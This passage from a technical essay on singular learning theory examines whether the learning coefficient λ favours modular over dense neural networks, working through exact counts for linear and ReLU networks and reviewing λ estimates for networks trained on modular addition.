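The comparison depends on the cutoff ε. At ε = 0.001, the combined penalty for the two connections of weight 0.1 is two thirds of the penalty for the connection of weight 1. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the combined penalty is a third larger than the single connection's. As ε goes to zero, it approaches twice the single connection's penalty, because only the number of variables matters in that limit.

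### Slope and total volume

The graded contribution does not agree with the definition of λ(ε). For a fixed weight w, a constraint multiplies the volume by (ε/w²)^(γ̃/2) once ε is below w². The logarithm of this factor has slope γ̃/2 in log ε, whatever the weight. A connection therefore contributes nothing to λ(ε) when ε is above w² and its full amount when ε is below w². For example, a connection with a weight of 0.1 contributes the full amount at ε = 0.0001, not half.

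The derivation obtains intermediate values by writing w as ε^k and reading off the exponent of ε. If k is fixed, the weight w changes with the cutoff ε, so the exponent describes a series of different networks. For a single network, an intermediate value instead measures the total reduction in log V(ε) due to the constraint.

As the cutoff ε tightens from 1 to 0.0001, a connection of weight 1 reduces the volume throughout. A connection of weight 0.1 starts to reduce it only at ε = 0.01, halfway along the logarithmic scale, and so causes half as much reduction in log volume. In the example with loss w²u², the allowed part of u's range shrinks to 1% for a weight of 1 and to 10% for a weight of 0.1. Specifying u to the required precision therefore takes about 6.6 bits for a weight of 1 and 3.3 bits for a weight of 0.1.

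A Bayesian comparison uses this total. In the code of Urdshals and colleagues, the length of a network's name is the logarithm of the whole parameter volume divided by V(ε), with ε proportional to 1/n. A direct calculation gives nearly the same proportions. With a uniform prior on u and a log-likelihood loss of w²u², the free energy for large w√n is

½ log n + log w + 0.12.

The table compares the measures at ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, using the exact integral for the last two columns. The sampling estimate assumes nβ = n and no tether.

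| Coupling weight | Cost by the logarithmic rule | Allowed share of u's range | λ(ε) | Sampling estimate of λ | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1/2 | 0.50 | 4.73 |
| 0.1 | 1/2 | 10% | 1/2 | 0.50 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 100% | jumps here | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The free energy for a weight of 0.1 is 51% of that for a weight of 1, close to the one half given by the rule. In the usual asymptotic formula, theorists drop log w as part of the bounded remainder because log n eventually outgrows it, but this happens extremely slowly. For a weight of 0.1, log w is still 1% of the leading term when n is 10²⁰⁰, so connection strength affects Bayesian learning at any realistic amount of data.

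A single sampling estimate gives the same value, 0.50, for weights of 1 and 0.1, so it cannot test whether the free energy varies gradually with the weight. Integrating the estimate divided by t from t = 0 to t = n, where t = nβ, gives the free energy relative to the prior, so researchers could recover it from estimates at many temperatures. They could also measure the volume directly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume around a trained network from a few samples. It measures the difference in behaviour with the KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another, and describes this choice as similar to the behavioural loss.

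The same reasoning applies to the small activations discussed earlier, which Bushnaq and colleagues treat as either used or unused. The loss for a weight on a coordinate of size σ follows the same formula, with σ in place of w. A coordinate of size 0.1 at ε = 0.0001 should therefore also count for half when measured by total volume.

### Where the rule can fail

The rule adds up the contributions of separate variables, which assumes that their constraints are independent. If two variables both equal ux and feed different outputs, the loss is (w₁² + w₂²)u². Two weights of 0.1 then act like a single weight of 0.14. At ε = 0.0001, together they contribute 0.58 of a full constraint, whereas the rule gives 1. Bushnaq and colleagues expect complete independence to be rare and offer the rule as a rough starting guess.

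It also assumes that every variable would remove the same number of degrees of freedom at weight 1, but the linear unit discussed earlier can remove ten or three, depending on its inputs. At ε = 0.0001, a connection of weight 0.1 removes five degrees of freedom if the unit would remove ten at weight 1. A connection of weight 1 to a unit that removes three has a smaller effect, so ranking these connections by weight alone would put them in the wrong order.

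The weight also depends on the units of the variable. Suppose M₁ computes 10ux instead of ux, and the coupling weight falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The network's output is the same for every u, and the loss is still 0.01u², but the rule's penalty at ε = 0.0001 falls from one half to zero. The parameter's range also matters. If u can vary between −10 and 10, only a tenth of that range is within the cutoff for a connection of weight 0.01 that takes ux as input. A safer test for a negligible connection is whether moving along the whole free direction changes the output by less than √ε.

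A similar difficulty arises when several weights carry one variable into M₂. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using the sum of the weights as the connection's strength, but weights of 0.5 and −0.5 to two different units would then cancel, although both units respond to the variable. Using the square root of the sum of the squared weights avoids this.

Finally, the loss must grow as w², which it does when M₂ responds smoothly to a small change and its first-order response is not zero. If M₂ squares wv before adding it to the output, the loss is proportional to w⁴u⁴, and the connection becomes negligible at a weight of about ε^(1/4) instead of √ε. At ε = 0.0001, a connection with weight 0.1 then removes roughly zero free directions, whereas the logarithmic rule would give half of one.

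### Finding modules with the rule

Bushnaq and colleagues propose using the rule to find modules in a trained network. They represent the network as a graph with activations as nodes and interactions as links, and look for the division into modules that minimises

Σ log(wᵢ/√ε),

where the sum runs over the interactions between modules. Interactions weaker than √ε count as absent.

This criterion penalises the number of crossing connections more heavily than a plain sum of their weights would. Suppose one division cuts a single connection of weight 1 and another cuts three connections of weight 0.1. The plain sum favours the second division (0.3 against 1), but at ε = 0.0001 the logarithmic sum favours the first (4.6 against 6.9). The criterion also needs a limit on the number or size of the modules, because putting the whole network into one module cuts nothing and gives a sum of zero.

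Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this proposal in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They first rewrote each layer's activations in new coordinates by removing directions with almost no variance, rotating the rest to line up with the derivatives of the next layer, and removing those that the next layer did not use. They then measured how strongly each new coordinate influenced each coordinate in the next layer, averaged over the data. Next they deleted interactions from smallest to largest to find E₀, the smallest interaction that the network needed for high accuracy. An interaction of size E became a link of strength log(E/E₀), so E₀ took the place of √ε.

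To choose the modules, they used the Leiden algorithm, a fast method for grouping the nodes of a graph. It looks for a high value of the modularity score

Q = (1/2S) Σ (eᵢⱼ − sᵢsⱼ/2S),

where the sum runs over pairs of nodes in the same module and adjacent layers. Here eᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between two nodes, sᵢ is the total strength of node i's links to the other layer, and S is the total strength of all links. The subtracted term is a baseline that depends only on the nodes' total strengths, so the score no longer automatically favours one large module.

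The score only approximates the original criterion. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to minimise the number of nodes whose removal would disconnect two modules, but they had no efficient way to compute it, so they counted links. The difference matters for the theory. If twenty units in M₂ take one activation in M₁ as input, there is one mediating variable but twenty crossing links.

Researchers tested the method on five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. These networks represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, so the researchers hoped each module would contain one frequency. In one network, 133 interactions across the attention layer and 82 across the next layer were enough to keep 99.9% accuracy. Yet the grouping separated frequencies "sometimes but not reliably". The clearest example came from the simplest of the five networks,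 for which they had tuned the algorithm's resolution setting. They found no evidence of modularity in language models.

The theoretical paper's conclusion describes the toy networks' representations more favourably, as modular, but the weaker description fits the results better. The logarithmic rule did not necessarily cause the failure, since the choice of coordinates, the measure of interaction or the clustering algorithm could also have caused it. The experiment also did not compare the modules with the network's degeneracy, so it tested the proposed use of the rule but not its derivation.

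In a later paper, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues use a different measure of separation, clusterability, which is the share of a layer's squared weights that lies inside clusters. When they split an image classifier's units into two clusters by the similarity of their weights or gradients, clusterability was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random split. By this measure, ordinary training had not produced well-separated clusters.

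High clusterability would not guarantee a low cost under the logarithmic rule. If a network has two equal clusters, with every internal weight equal to 1 and every crossing weight equal to 0.1, its clusterability is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 99%, because a crossing weight counts for only a hundredth as much as an internal one. At ε = 0.0001, the logarithmic rule would still give each crossing connection half the cost of an internal one.

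Golechha and colleagues also trained networks with an extra term in the loss that rewards clusterability. With this term, a one-layer transformer learned modular addition completely, and the weights in each of its components became fully clustered. Bushnaq and colleagues say that their argument could fail if real networks have no modular solutions with low loss. Such solutions do exist for this small task, at least within each weight matrix, although the network needed the extra term to reach one. Across the tasks Golechha and colleagues tested, the clusters were no more specialised than those of ordinarily trained networks.

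## A modular and a dense network of the same architecture

The constrained loss and the logarithmic rule both start with a modular network and measure how much freedom its connections remove. But training can reach any parameter setting that the architecture allows, including settings in which every part of the network feeds every other part. Low λ therefore favours modular solutions only if they have a lower λ than these dense alternatives when every weight, including the coupling weights, can vary.

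### The objection that modules add constraints

In an online discussion in 2022, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes questioned an early form of the argument, in which the parameters inside a module can take any configuration that preserves the module's output. Another participant restated the objection, saying that a whole network is also a module in this sense, so the argument lacks a step. Its supporters would have to show that two modules of n/2 parameters each together have more freedom than one network of n parameters. One might even expect the reverse, since two modules must produce particular behaviour in two places instead of one.

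The same participant gave a looser reason for expecting modular solutions to have more freedom, but did not supply the missing step. Modularity seems to go with abstraction, abstraction with generality, and generality with broad regions of low loss. Modules also pass on only small summaries of what they compute, and Hebbar's work had suggested that discarding information about the input broadens a solution. When a third person asked whether more constraints meant less freedom, the participant agreed that the original argument seemed at first sight to support the opposite conclusion.

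A single network can have fewer or more free parameter directions than a pair of modules with the same total number of weights. Linear networks with eight weights show this. Two modules, each with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, have two free directions, one rescaling per module. A single network with four inputs, one hidden unit and four outputs has one. A single network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, computing a map of rank two, has four. But these networks compute different kinds of function, and a learner with one task and one architecture never has to choose between them.

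Bushnaq and colleagues supply part of the missing step by comparing interacting and non-interacting free directions, but they take the directions as given. They therefore claim only that modularity is associated with a lower λ "all else equal", and accept that a particular non-modular network may have a lower λ than a modular one. Because they do not count the freedom gained or lost by changing the coupling weights, they concede that most real loss landscapes may contain many more non-modular solutions than modular ones. They also concede that the solution with the lowest loss and lowest λ may typically be non-modular. Still, they know of no compelling reason for non-modular networks to have an advantage.

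For three simple architectures, the count that includes the coupling weights can be worked out exactly.

### A single linear layer

Let the network compute y = Wx, and write W₀ for the original matrix. The behavioural loss is

L_B = (1/n) Σ ‖(W − W₀)x‖².

The loss depends only on the difference between W and W₀, so it has the same shape around every W₀. If the inputs are linearly independent on the data, every entry of W contributes a squared term, and λ is half the number of weights. The low-loss volume V(ε) is also the same for every W₀ at any given cutoff ε, as long as the low-loss region does not reach the edge of the allowed range.

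With four inputs and four outputs, the effective parameter count is 16 for any W. If W is block-diagonal, with two modules of two inputs and two outputs each, eight of its entries are coupling weights equal to zero. These zeros need as much precision as the other entries, because raising any entry by δ, whether from 0 or from 1, adds δ times an input to an output. The count falls to 8 only if the eight zeros are held fixed.

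The inputs here are independent, so different matrices give different outputs, and the task alone determines whether W is block-diagonal. If the inputs instead obey a linear relation, several matrices fit. For instance, if the first and third inputs are always equal, the first output can use either one, but only one of these options keeps the modules separate. Both matrices lie on the same plane of solutions and have the same λ.

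### A linear network with a narrow middle

Adding two hidden units between the four inputs and four outputs, still without a nonlinearity, gives a network with 16 weights that computes a map of rank two.

Aoyagi's formula gives λ for linear networks of any depth. Let r be the rank of the map, and let Mₛ be the width of layer s minus r, counting the inputs and outputs as layers. The formula uses the ℓ + 1 layers with the least excess width. The sum T of their excess widths must be at least ℓMₛ for every layer in the group and less than ℓMₛ for every layer outside it. Write Q for the sum of the squares of those excess widths, and a for T − ℓ(⌈T/ℓ⌉ − 1), where ⌈T/ℓ⌉ is T/ℓ rounded up. Then

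λ = (r(d_in + d_out) − r²)/2 + T²/(4ℓ) − Q/4 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ),

and the multiplicity is a(ℓ − a) + 1. The first term is half the number of independent ways to change a rank-r map while keeping its rank. The other terms are the cost of spare width, and they add up to zero if any layer is exactly r units wide.

The narrow network has such a layer, so its effective parameter count is 2 × 8 − 4 = 12. The formula depends on the widths and the rank, but not on which inputs affect which outputs, because invertible changes of coordinates on the inputs and outputs can turn any rank-two map into any other, including a block-diagonal one. Absorbing these changes into the two weight matrices is a smooth, invertible change of parameters that alters the loss by at most a constant factor, so it leaves λ the same.

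If the map is block-diagonal, with rank one in each block, two separate modules can compute it. Each has two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, so together they have eight weights and an effective parameter count of 6. The dense network has eight more weights, which couple the modules. These account for the other 6 of its 12 effective parameters and add two free directions. Comparing the two counts does not show that modularity halves the effective count, because the comparison leaves out what it takes to keep the coupling weights close to zero.

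The error grows with the number of modules. For a network with d inputs, r hidden units and d outputs, the true count is r(2d − r). Dividing all three layers equally among k modules and fixing the coupling weights gives an apparent count of r(2d − r)/k, which is a tenth of the true count when there are ten modules.

Mixing the two hidden units gives four free directions, as at the linear link between modules. Two of them rescale the hidden units and keep the network modular. The two extra directions blend the units, so that each carries information from both halves of the input. The network then has dense weights but computes the same block-diagonal function. The modular and dense solutions form one continuous set with the same λ throughout, so a learner has no reason based on λ to prefer the modular solution.

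Weight decay does not give a reason either, because rotating the two hidden units does not change the sum of the squared weights. A penalty on the weights' absolute values would typically favour settings with more zeros, but that preference would come from the penalty, not from degeneracy.

Extra width frees many of the coupling weights, but the dense network's effective parameter count is still the same whether or not the map is block-diagonal. With four hidden units instead of two, the dense network has 32 weights and, for a map of rank two, an effective count of 15. Two modules with two hidden units each have 16 weights and an effective count of 8. The 16 coupling weights therefore add seven effective parameters and nine free directions.

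Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, checked the formula by sampling. The networks had 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and their hidden width took 20 values between 1 and 100. Theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r², and the fitted curve had terms of 87.3r and −0.429r². The curve has the predicted shape, but both coefficients are 13–14% too small. The experiment varied the rank but not the block structure, so it supports the formula without directly testing the tie between modular and dense maps.

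### One layer of ReLU units

Let a network without biases have d_in inputs, h hidden ReLU units and d_out outputs. Unit i has incoming weights wᵢ and an outgoing weight vᵢₖ to output k. If these change by small amounts δwᵢ and δvᵢₖ, then on the inputs where the unit is on, its contribution to output k changes by

(δvᵢₖ wᵢ + vᵢₖ δwᵢ) · x.

On the inputs where the unit is off, its contribution stays at zero. If no other unit switches at the same boundary, the other units cannot cancel this change on one side of the boundary without producing an error on the other. The output therefore stays the same only if the bracket is zero for every k. That leaves one free direction, the usual rescaling of the unit. The effective parameter count is

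h(d_in + d_out − 1).

The result requires each unit to have at least one nonzero outgoing weight and to be on for some training inputs and off for others. No two units may share a switching boundary, which also rules out two units with exactly opposite incoming weights. The training inputs must vary enough in each region between the boundaries to determine a linear function there. Both block-diagonal and dense networks can meet all of these conditions.

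A network with four inputs, six hidden units and four outputs has 48 weights and an effective parameter count of 42, whether it is modular or dense. Two modules with three hidden units each have 24 weights in total and an effective count of 18. The 24 coupling weights therefore add 24 effective parameters and no free directions. Moving an outgoing coupling weight away from zero adds a unit's activation to the other module's output, and moving an incoming one tilts the unit's boundary.

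| Architecture | Weights | Effective count, modular or dense | Weights inside two equal modules | Effective count with coupling weights fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 4 → 4 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Linear, 4 → 2 → 4, rank 2 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| ReLU, 4 → 6 → 4 | 48 | 42 | 24 | 18 |

The two networks also have equal counts with other versions of the hidden layer. In Aoyagi's theorem for ReLU networks, a hidden bias is the weight on one more input, so including biases raises the count to h(d_in + d_out). For smooth activation functions such as swish, Kurumadani gives a Hessian rank of d_in + d_out for each hidden unit that the task requires. Every weight of such a unit counts, because rescaling its incoming and outgoing weights now changes the network's output.

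### Idle units and shared units

In all three cases, every working part adds the same amount to λ wherever its connections go, so one solution can have a lower λ than another only if it leaves more of the architecture unused. A modular solution might do so because it needs fewer working parts, or because its modules contain slack that coupling would remove.

An example with ReLU units and biases shows both. Suppose a network with two bounded inputs, four hidden units and two outputs must compute y₁ = ReLU(x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₂). It has 20 parameters. In the modular solution, two hidden units compute the outputs, and the other two have biases so low that they never switch on. All the parameters of these idle units are free, and the effective count is 8.

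In a dense solution, the two spare units both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and send it to y₁ with weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel, so the outputs are unchanged. But any change of parameters must now preserve this cancellation to keep the outputs the same, which adds four effective parameters, for a total of 12. At equal loss, λ is 4 for the modular solution and 6 for the dense one. By the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner with 10,000 data points would favour the modular solution by a factor of about 10⁸.

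Sharing a hidden unit between outputs can reverse the result. Suppose a network has ten inputs, two hidden units with biases, and two outputs that must compute y₁ = s(x) and y₂ = 2s(x), where s is a single ReLU unit's activation. The network has 26 parameters. If each output has its own module, both hidden units compute s. Because they switch on together, they can mix, which gives four free directions and an effective parameter count of 22. If one unit instead serves both outputs, the other can stay off permanently, and the count falls to 12.

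A path connects the two solutions without any increase in loss. Starting from the modular solution, the second output can gradually shift its weight from its own unit to the other module's unit. Once its original unit has no outgoing weight, that unit's bias can fall until the unit never switches on. The solution with a connection between modules then has a λ lower by 5, because both modules need the same intermediate result and the connected network has to compute it only once. Bushnaq and colleagues did not know of a reason of this kind.

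Modularity should therefore have an advantage when the parts of a task can share little computation and the dense alternatives perform unnecessary computation. Low-rank activations and synchronised neurons can also create free parameter directions, but they occur in dense networks too. The upper bound for coupled modules is not enough to compare the two networks, because it holds the coupling weights fixed and gives no lower bound on λ for a dense solution.

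### Program length and error correction

The number of working parts resembles the length of a computer program, so a theorem bounding λ by program length would guarantee a low λ for any modular solution with a short description. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) proves a related result but leaves this bound as a conjecture.

The argument starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian learning over all computer programs. If the learner gives equal weight to every program of some fixed length, short solutions automatically get more total weight. A solution that needs K bits can be padded with arbitrary bits that the computer never uses, so at least a fraction 2^(−K) of the programs implement it. The learner's total prediction error, measured in bits, then exceeds that of the true program by at most K.

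Bushnaq derives a similar bound for a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over a network's parameters. Choose any reference setting and a tolerance ε. The learner's total error is at most the reference's error, plus the tolerance on each prediction, plus

log₂(total parameter volume / matching volume).

The matching volume consists of the parameter settings whose log-probabilities are within ε of the reference's on every possible input. The logarithm is a description length, like the length of a network's codeword in Urdshals and colleagues' coding scheme. The bound holds for any amount of data, even if the new inputs don't resemble the training inputs. Agreement on every input is stricter than average agreement on the training data, so Bushnaq expects the corresponding learning coefficient to be at least as large as the usual one.

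This wider set of inputs can break ties between modular and dense solutions. In the single linear layer, the two matrices that use the first and third inputs interchangeably produce the same outputs only when those inputs match. Including inputs where they differ therefore removes the free direction between the matrices.

Bringing in program length requires showing that a network's description is no longer than the program's, apart from a fixed extra length for simulating a computer on the network. Bushnaq considers this false for arbitrary architectures, since a family of polynomials also counts as a network under the post's definition. The claim is unproved for transformers that write out intermediate steps, although they can simulate a computer with limited memory. The difficulty is keeping unused parameters from interfering with the computation, whatever values they take. Coupling weights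 pose the same problem because a network multiplies by every weight, even those that happen to be zero, whereas a computer never reads the padding after a program.

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) assigns a learning coefficient, λ, to a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer. It builds on the view of programs as singularities in *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021). Each entry in the machine's table of instructions becomes a probability distribution, so a universal machine that reads the table may occasionally receive a wrong entry. The parameters are the probabilities of these errors. Two machines that compute the same function can have different λ, so a Bayesian learner can prefer one algorithm to the other.

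In one of Murfet and Troiani's examples, a machine first sorts its inputs into two classes and then uses different instructions for each class. For each possible error i, let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways a single occurrence of i can spoil the output on input x. Up to a factor of two, the Hessian entry for errors i and j is the average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x). If i affects only the first class and j only the second, this product is zero on every input, so the entry is zero. They call the resulting block of zeros the geometric signature of control flow.

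This block of zeros does not lower the Hessian's rank. Functions that are nonzero only on different inputs cannot cancel each other, so the ranks of the two blocks add. Instructions used for both classes can have overlapping effects, which may give a lower rank. As with the sum rule for separate networks, the structure shows that the two parts are independent, but not that independence lowers λ.

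Their bound on λ comes from error correction. Allow only a chosen set of d possible errors, and suppose that the machine still gives the right output whenever at most C of them occur. On the restricted parameter space,

λ ≤ d/(2(C + 1)).

Murfet and Troiani apply this to a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. The machine has 30 possible errors. When it runs for two steps on six short strings, 24 of these errors can each occur alone without changing an output, so λ is at most 6, instead of 12, on those 24 parameters. The Hessian for all 30 parameters has rank only 4.

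The bound favors programs that tolerate errors, regardless of how long they are or how separate their parts are. A program can become more tolerant by repeating a computation and taking a majority vote, which makes it longer. Murfet and Troiani mention an earlier suggestion that evolution in noisy conditions tends to produce both error correction and modularity, but their theorem does not connect error correction to modularity.

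### The retina experiments

The only direct comparison from the time of the 2022 discussion used a very small vision task. A group that included Bushnaq trained networks with fewer than 20 units on an artificial retina four pixels wide and two high. The networks had to report whether target patterns were present on the left and on the right. A separate module could handle each side, and a small final part could combine the answers.

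The 2022 group had trouble obtaining modular solutions at first. Kashtan and Alon had reported in 2005 that evolving networks became modular on this task if the goal alternated between finding patterns on both sides and finding one on either side. The 2022 group did not copy their procedure exactly, and its networks stayed non-modular under both fixed and alternating goals across a range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods. A 2013 experiment on nearly the same task had obtained modular networks by limiting the number of connections.

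The group proposed testing flatness by slightly changing the parameters of modular and non-modular solutions and seeing how quickly the loss rises. In a later list of experiment ideas, it said that its own trials on the retina task seemed to support the expectation that modular solutions are broader, and it asked others to replicate the result. It did not report loss curves, the number of networks or any measure of the difference, so this is weak evidence even for the retina task.

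The loss increase from small random weight changes is also a poor measure of λ. Take a single ReLU unit that computes v·ReLU(wx) with vw = 1, where the positive inputs contribute a mean square of 1. Independent noise of variance σ² on the two weights raises the loss by about σ²(v² + w²). This is 2σ² at v = w = 1 and about 100σ² at w = 10, v = 0.1. Both settings give the same function and have λ = 1/2, but the second looks fifty times sharper. If modular networks came from a training method that also kept their weights small or balanced, they could appear flatter for that reason alone.

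Deciding which networks count as modular is also difficult. A reader of the group's list trained image classifiers on pairs of handwritten digits placed side by side. Some were trained to add the two digits, and others to compute a weighted sum whose coefficients changed during training. The reader then replaced one digit, kept the other, and measured how much the activations changed relative to their size. The change averaged 0.68 for the fixed task and 0.55 for the changing one, over about four runs each. This suggests somewhat more separation with changing goals, but the reader was dissatisfied with the measure and did not test flatness.

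No later measurement of λ for modular and non-modular solutions to the same task appears to have been published. A fair comparison would train both kinds of network on the same architecture to the same loss and sample all the weights, including the coupling weights. Sampling only the weights inside the modules would build in the factor of k from the linear example, so the modular networks would appear to have more free directions even where the true counts are equal.

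## Networks trained on modular arithmetic: several circuits for one task

Modular addition is addition that wraps around to 0 at a chosen number p, usually a prime. With p = 53, for example, 50 + 10 gives 7. Small networks trained on this task often contain several circuits that each compute the answer independently, so researchers can use them to study what happens to λ when parts of a network work in parallel on the same output.

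The network receives two numbers, a and b, and produces a score for every possible answer c. A network that has learned the rule places each number on a circle. For some whole number k, called the frequency, it represents a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/p. Trigonometric identities then give the sine and cosine for a + b, and the score for answer c is

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

This is 1 when c is correct and lower for every other c. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) describes these steps in a transformer that used only a few frequencies, which differed between random seeds. The weights that carry out the steps for one frequency form a circuit, and the network adds the scores from all its circuits.

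A single circuit ranks the correct answer first by a small margin. With p = 53, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.993. Adding a second circuit with a different frequency widens the margin, because a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the correct one at one frequency usually scores lower at the other. With frequencies 1 and 7, the correct answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.67.

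Inside the network, the circuits are fairly separate. The heatmaps in *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) suggest that each neuron responds mainly to the sine and cosine of a single frequency. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which used p = 97, five frequencies accounted for 98.5% of the squared size of a transformer's embedding weights, but only about 75% in two networks without attention. These figures come from one training run per architecture. The circuits combine at the output scores, where each contributes to every answer.

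### The 2023 estimates

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, estimated λ for such networks during a two-day hackathon. Their network maps each input number to a short embedding vector and multiplies each vector by its own weight matrix. It then adds the results, applies GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and maps the hidden units to p scores. They trained it for five primes between 23 and 53 and averaged five runs for each. They report network sizes of about 500 to 8,000 neurons, but probably mean parameters, since the example in their published code, *DevInterp / use of SGLD to estimate learning coefficient*, has 48 hidden units.

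They sampled with SGLD. The example settings are 3,000 steps of size 0.001, batches of 64 and a tether of strength 5.

For networks that generalised to unseen sums, the estimated learning coefficient grew almost exactly linearly with p, at about 8p. This is twice the theoretical value for a single circuit, which Panickssery and Vaintrob put at 4p, leaving the derivation to a later post. Two embedding coordinates for each of the p inputs and two output weights for each of the p answers would give 4p. Panickssery and Vaintrob define the learning coefficient as the exponent d in a volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so their d is the effective parameter count, 2λ. They do not state whether they doubled the sampler's output to match this definition. If they did not, the discrepancy is a factor of four.

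To see how memorisation affects the estimate, Panickssery and Vaintrob trained the same architecture on a table of answers that were random except that a combined with b gives the same result as b combined with a. No rule predicts the missing entries, so the network can only memorise. The estimate grew roughly as p². Up to p = 25 it was close to the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. At p = 25, 0.8p² is 500, compared with 200 for a generalising network, whose estimate is 8p. The quadratic fit was worse for larger tables, which Panickssery and Vaintrob attribute to the networks being too small to memorise the tables well.

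The quadratic result fits the idea that each memorised example takes up about one effective parameter, which Dmitry Vaintrob and Kaarel describe as folklore in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*. The match is inexact because the order of a and b does not matter. This means 80% of the table contains only about 0.48p² distinct facts, so a network that exploited the symmetry could use fewer parameters.

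With p = 53, different runs learned between four and seven parallel circuits, which Panickssery and Vaintrob counted by looking for near-perfect circles in two-dimensional projections of the embedding. The estimates of λ for all these networks were within about 10% of each other. If each circuit added the same amount to λ, the estimate for seven circuits would be 75% higher than for four.

### Circuits that can do each other's work

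The sum rule for separate outputs does not cover these circuits, because they share their outputs and a change in one can make up for a change in another. The simplest network of this kind is

f = (θ₁ + θ₂)x,

where each parameter stands for one circuit. Suppose the correct output is x, scaled to have a mean square of 1. The loss is

L = (θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)².

Either circuit can perform the whole task, with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0 or the reverse, or the two can share it in any proportion. As with the earlier pair of modules that had a shared output and identical inputs, all these solutions lie on one line, so λ is 1/2 rather than 1.

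A theorem in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* confirms that λ is exactly half the Hessian's rank for a model that is linear in its parameters. The rank here is 1, whether the network has two parallel circuits or seven.

Real circuits overlap less than those in this example because their scores are different functions. Over the complete addition table, cosines of two different frequencies are uncorrelated. If the network computes θ₁ times one cosine plus θ₂ times the other, and the two amplitudes change by δ₁ and δ₂, the mean squared change in the scores is (δ₁² + δ₂²)/2. A change in one circuit therefore cannot cancel a change in the other, and λ for the two amplitudes is 1, as for separate outputs.

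The circuits are interchangeable because of the training loss. The hackathon networks were trained with cross-entropy, which falls as the correct answer's score rises above the others, and a network can widen that gap with either frequency. The behavioural loss instead requires every score to stay the same. Each circuit's amplitude therefore matters under that loss, so the 2023 result does not show that redundant circuits are free in Bushnaq and colleagues' sense.

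### A union of solution sets

Panickssery and Vaintrob explain λ's weak dependence on the number of circuits slightly differently. They treat the parameter settings in which a given circuit works as a flat subspace of parameter space. If one working circuit is enough, the solutions are the union of these subspaces, and a network with several working circuits lies where the subspaces for those circuits cross. λ at the crossing then equals λ along a single subspace.

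They also define an idealised loss for a network with c circuits that needs any k of them. For each set of c − k + 1 subspaces, the loss multiplies the squared distances to those subspaces, and it then adds up the products. The sum is zero exactly when at least k circuits work.

For k = 1, the only product contains all the distances. If each circuit fixes its own D coordinates, each squared distance is a sum of D squares, with λ = D/2. By the product rule, the whole network also has λ = D/2 for any number of circuits. Extra circuits raise only the multiplicity, as in the cross w₁²w₂².

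The Hessian would give a different answer. At the crossing for k = 1, the Hessian is zero, and if the network needed every circuit, the Hessian's rank would be proportional to the number of circuits. The estimates showed neither pattern, which Panickssery and Vaintrob count in favour of λ.

They suggest that the estimate of 8p, twice the value for one circuit, may mean that the sampler was exploring solutions with at least two working circuits. Their own formula does not give 8p in that case. The following calculation is new. Shrink all c distances together to a small size s. Every product is then proportional to s^(2(c−k+1)), while the volume of the region is proportional to s^(cD), so

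λ = (D/2) · c/(c − k + 1).

No other way of shrinking the distances gives a smaller exponent. With D = 4p, the effective parameter counts are:

| Working circuits needed | Network with 4 circuits | Network with 7 circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4p | 4p |
| 2 | 5.3p | 4.7p |
| 3 | 8p | 5.6p |
| All | 16p | 28p |

If the network needs two circuits, the count differs by only about 12% between networks with four circuits and those with seven, which is close to the observed spread. But both values are well below 8p. If two circuits are needed, the count is 8p only at a point where exactly two work, and every trained network had at least four. The union of solution sets can therefore explain why the estimates hardly varied, but not the factor of two, which needs another explanation, such as the finite temperature or an error in the sampler.

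Panickssery and Vaintrob note that the full network's loss is significantly better than this picture implies. The scores for frequencies 1 and 7 show how this can happen. Adding the second circuit widens the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong answer from 0.007 to 0.33, which improves the loss too much for the second circuit to be just a redundant copy.

### When the number of circuits should matter

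Panickssery and Vaintrob use a simple statistical model and expect three regimes, depending on the size of the circuits' weights. Strong regularisation, meaning a heavy penalty on large weights, keeps the circuits small, and λ should then be proportional to the number of circuits. Weak regularisation lets the circuits grow until the estimate becomes degenerate. They expect λ to be independent of the number of circuits only between these two extremes. They report no experiment that varies the regularisation to test this.

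The regimes are consistent with cross-entropy loss. When the scores are small, the network gives the correct answer a probability well below 1, so losing any circuit raises the loss substantially. Once the scores are very large, the loss is nearly zero and stays there if a circuit weakens. The loss never reaches an exact minimum at finite weights, so λ as strictly defined by the limit does not apply, and any estimate depends on the scale at which the sampler explores.

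Training with squared error would remove most of the redundancy. If the target is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, an exact fit needs all (p − 1)/2 frequencies in equal amounts. For p = 53, that means 26 frequencies. Five would account for only 19% of the variation in the target, although they could still rank the correct answer first every time. Each circuit would therefore fit a different part of the target, and their contributions to λ should add.

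### How far the 2023 result can be trusted

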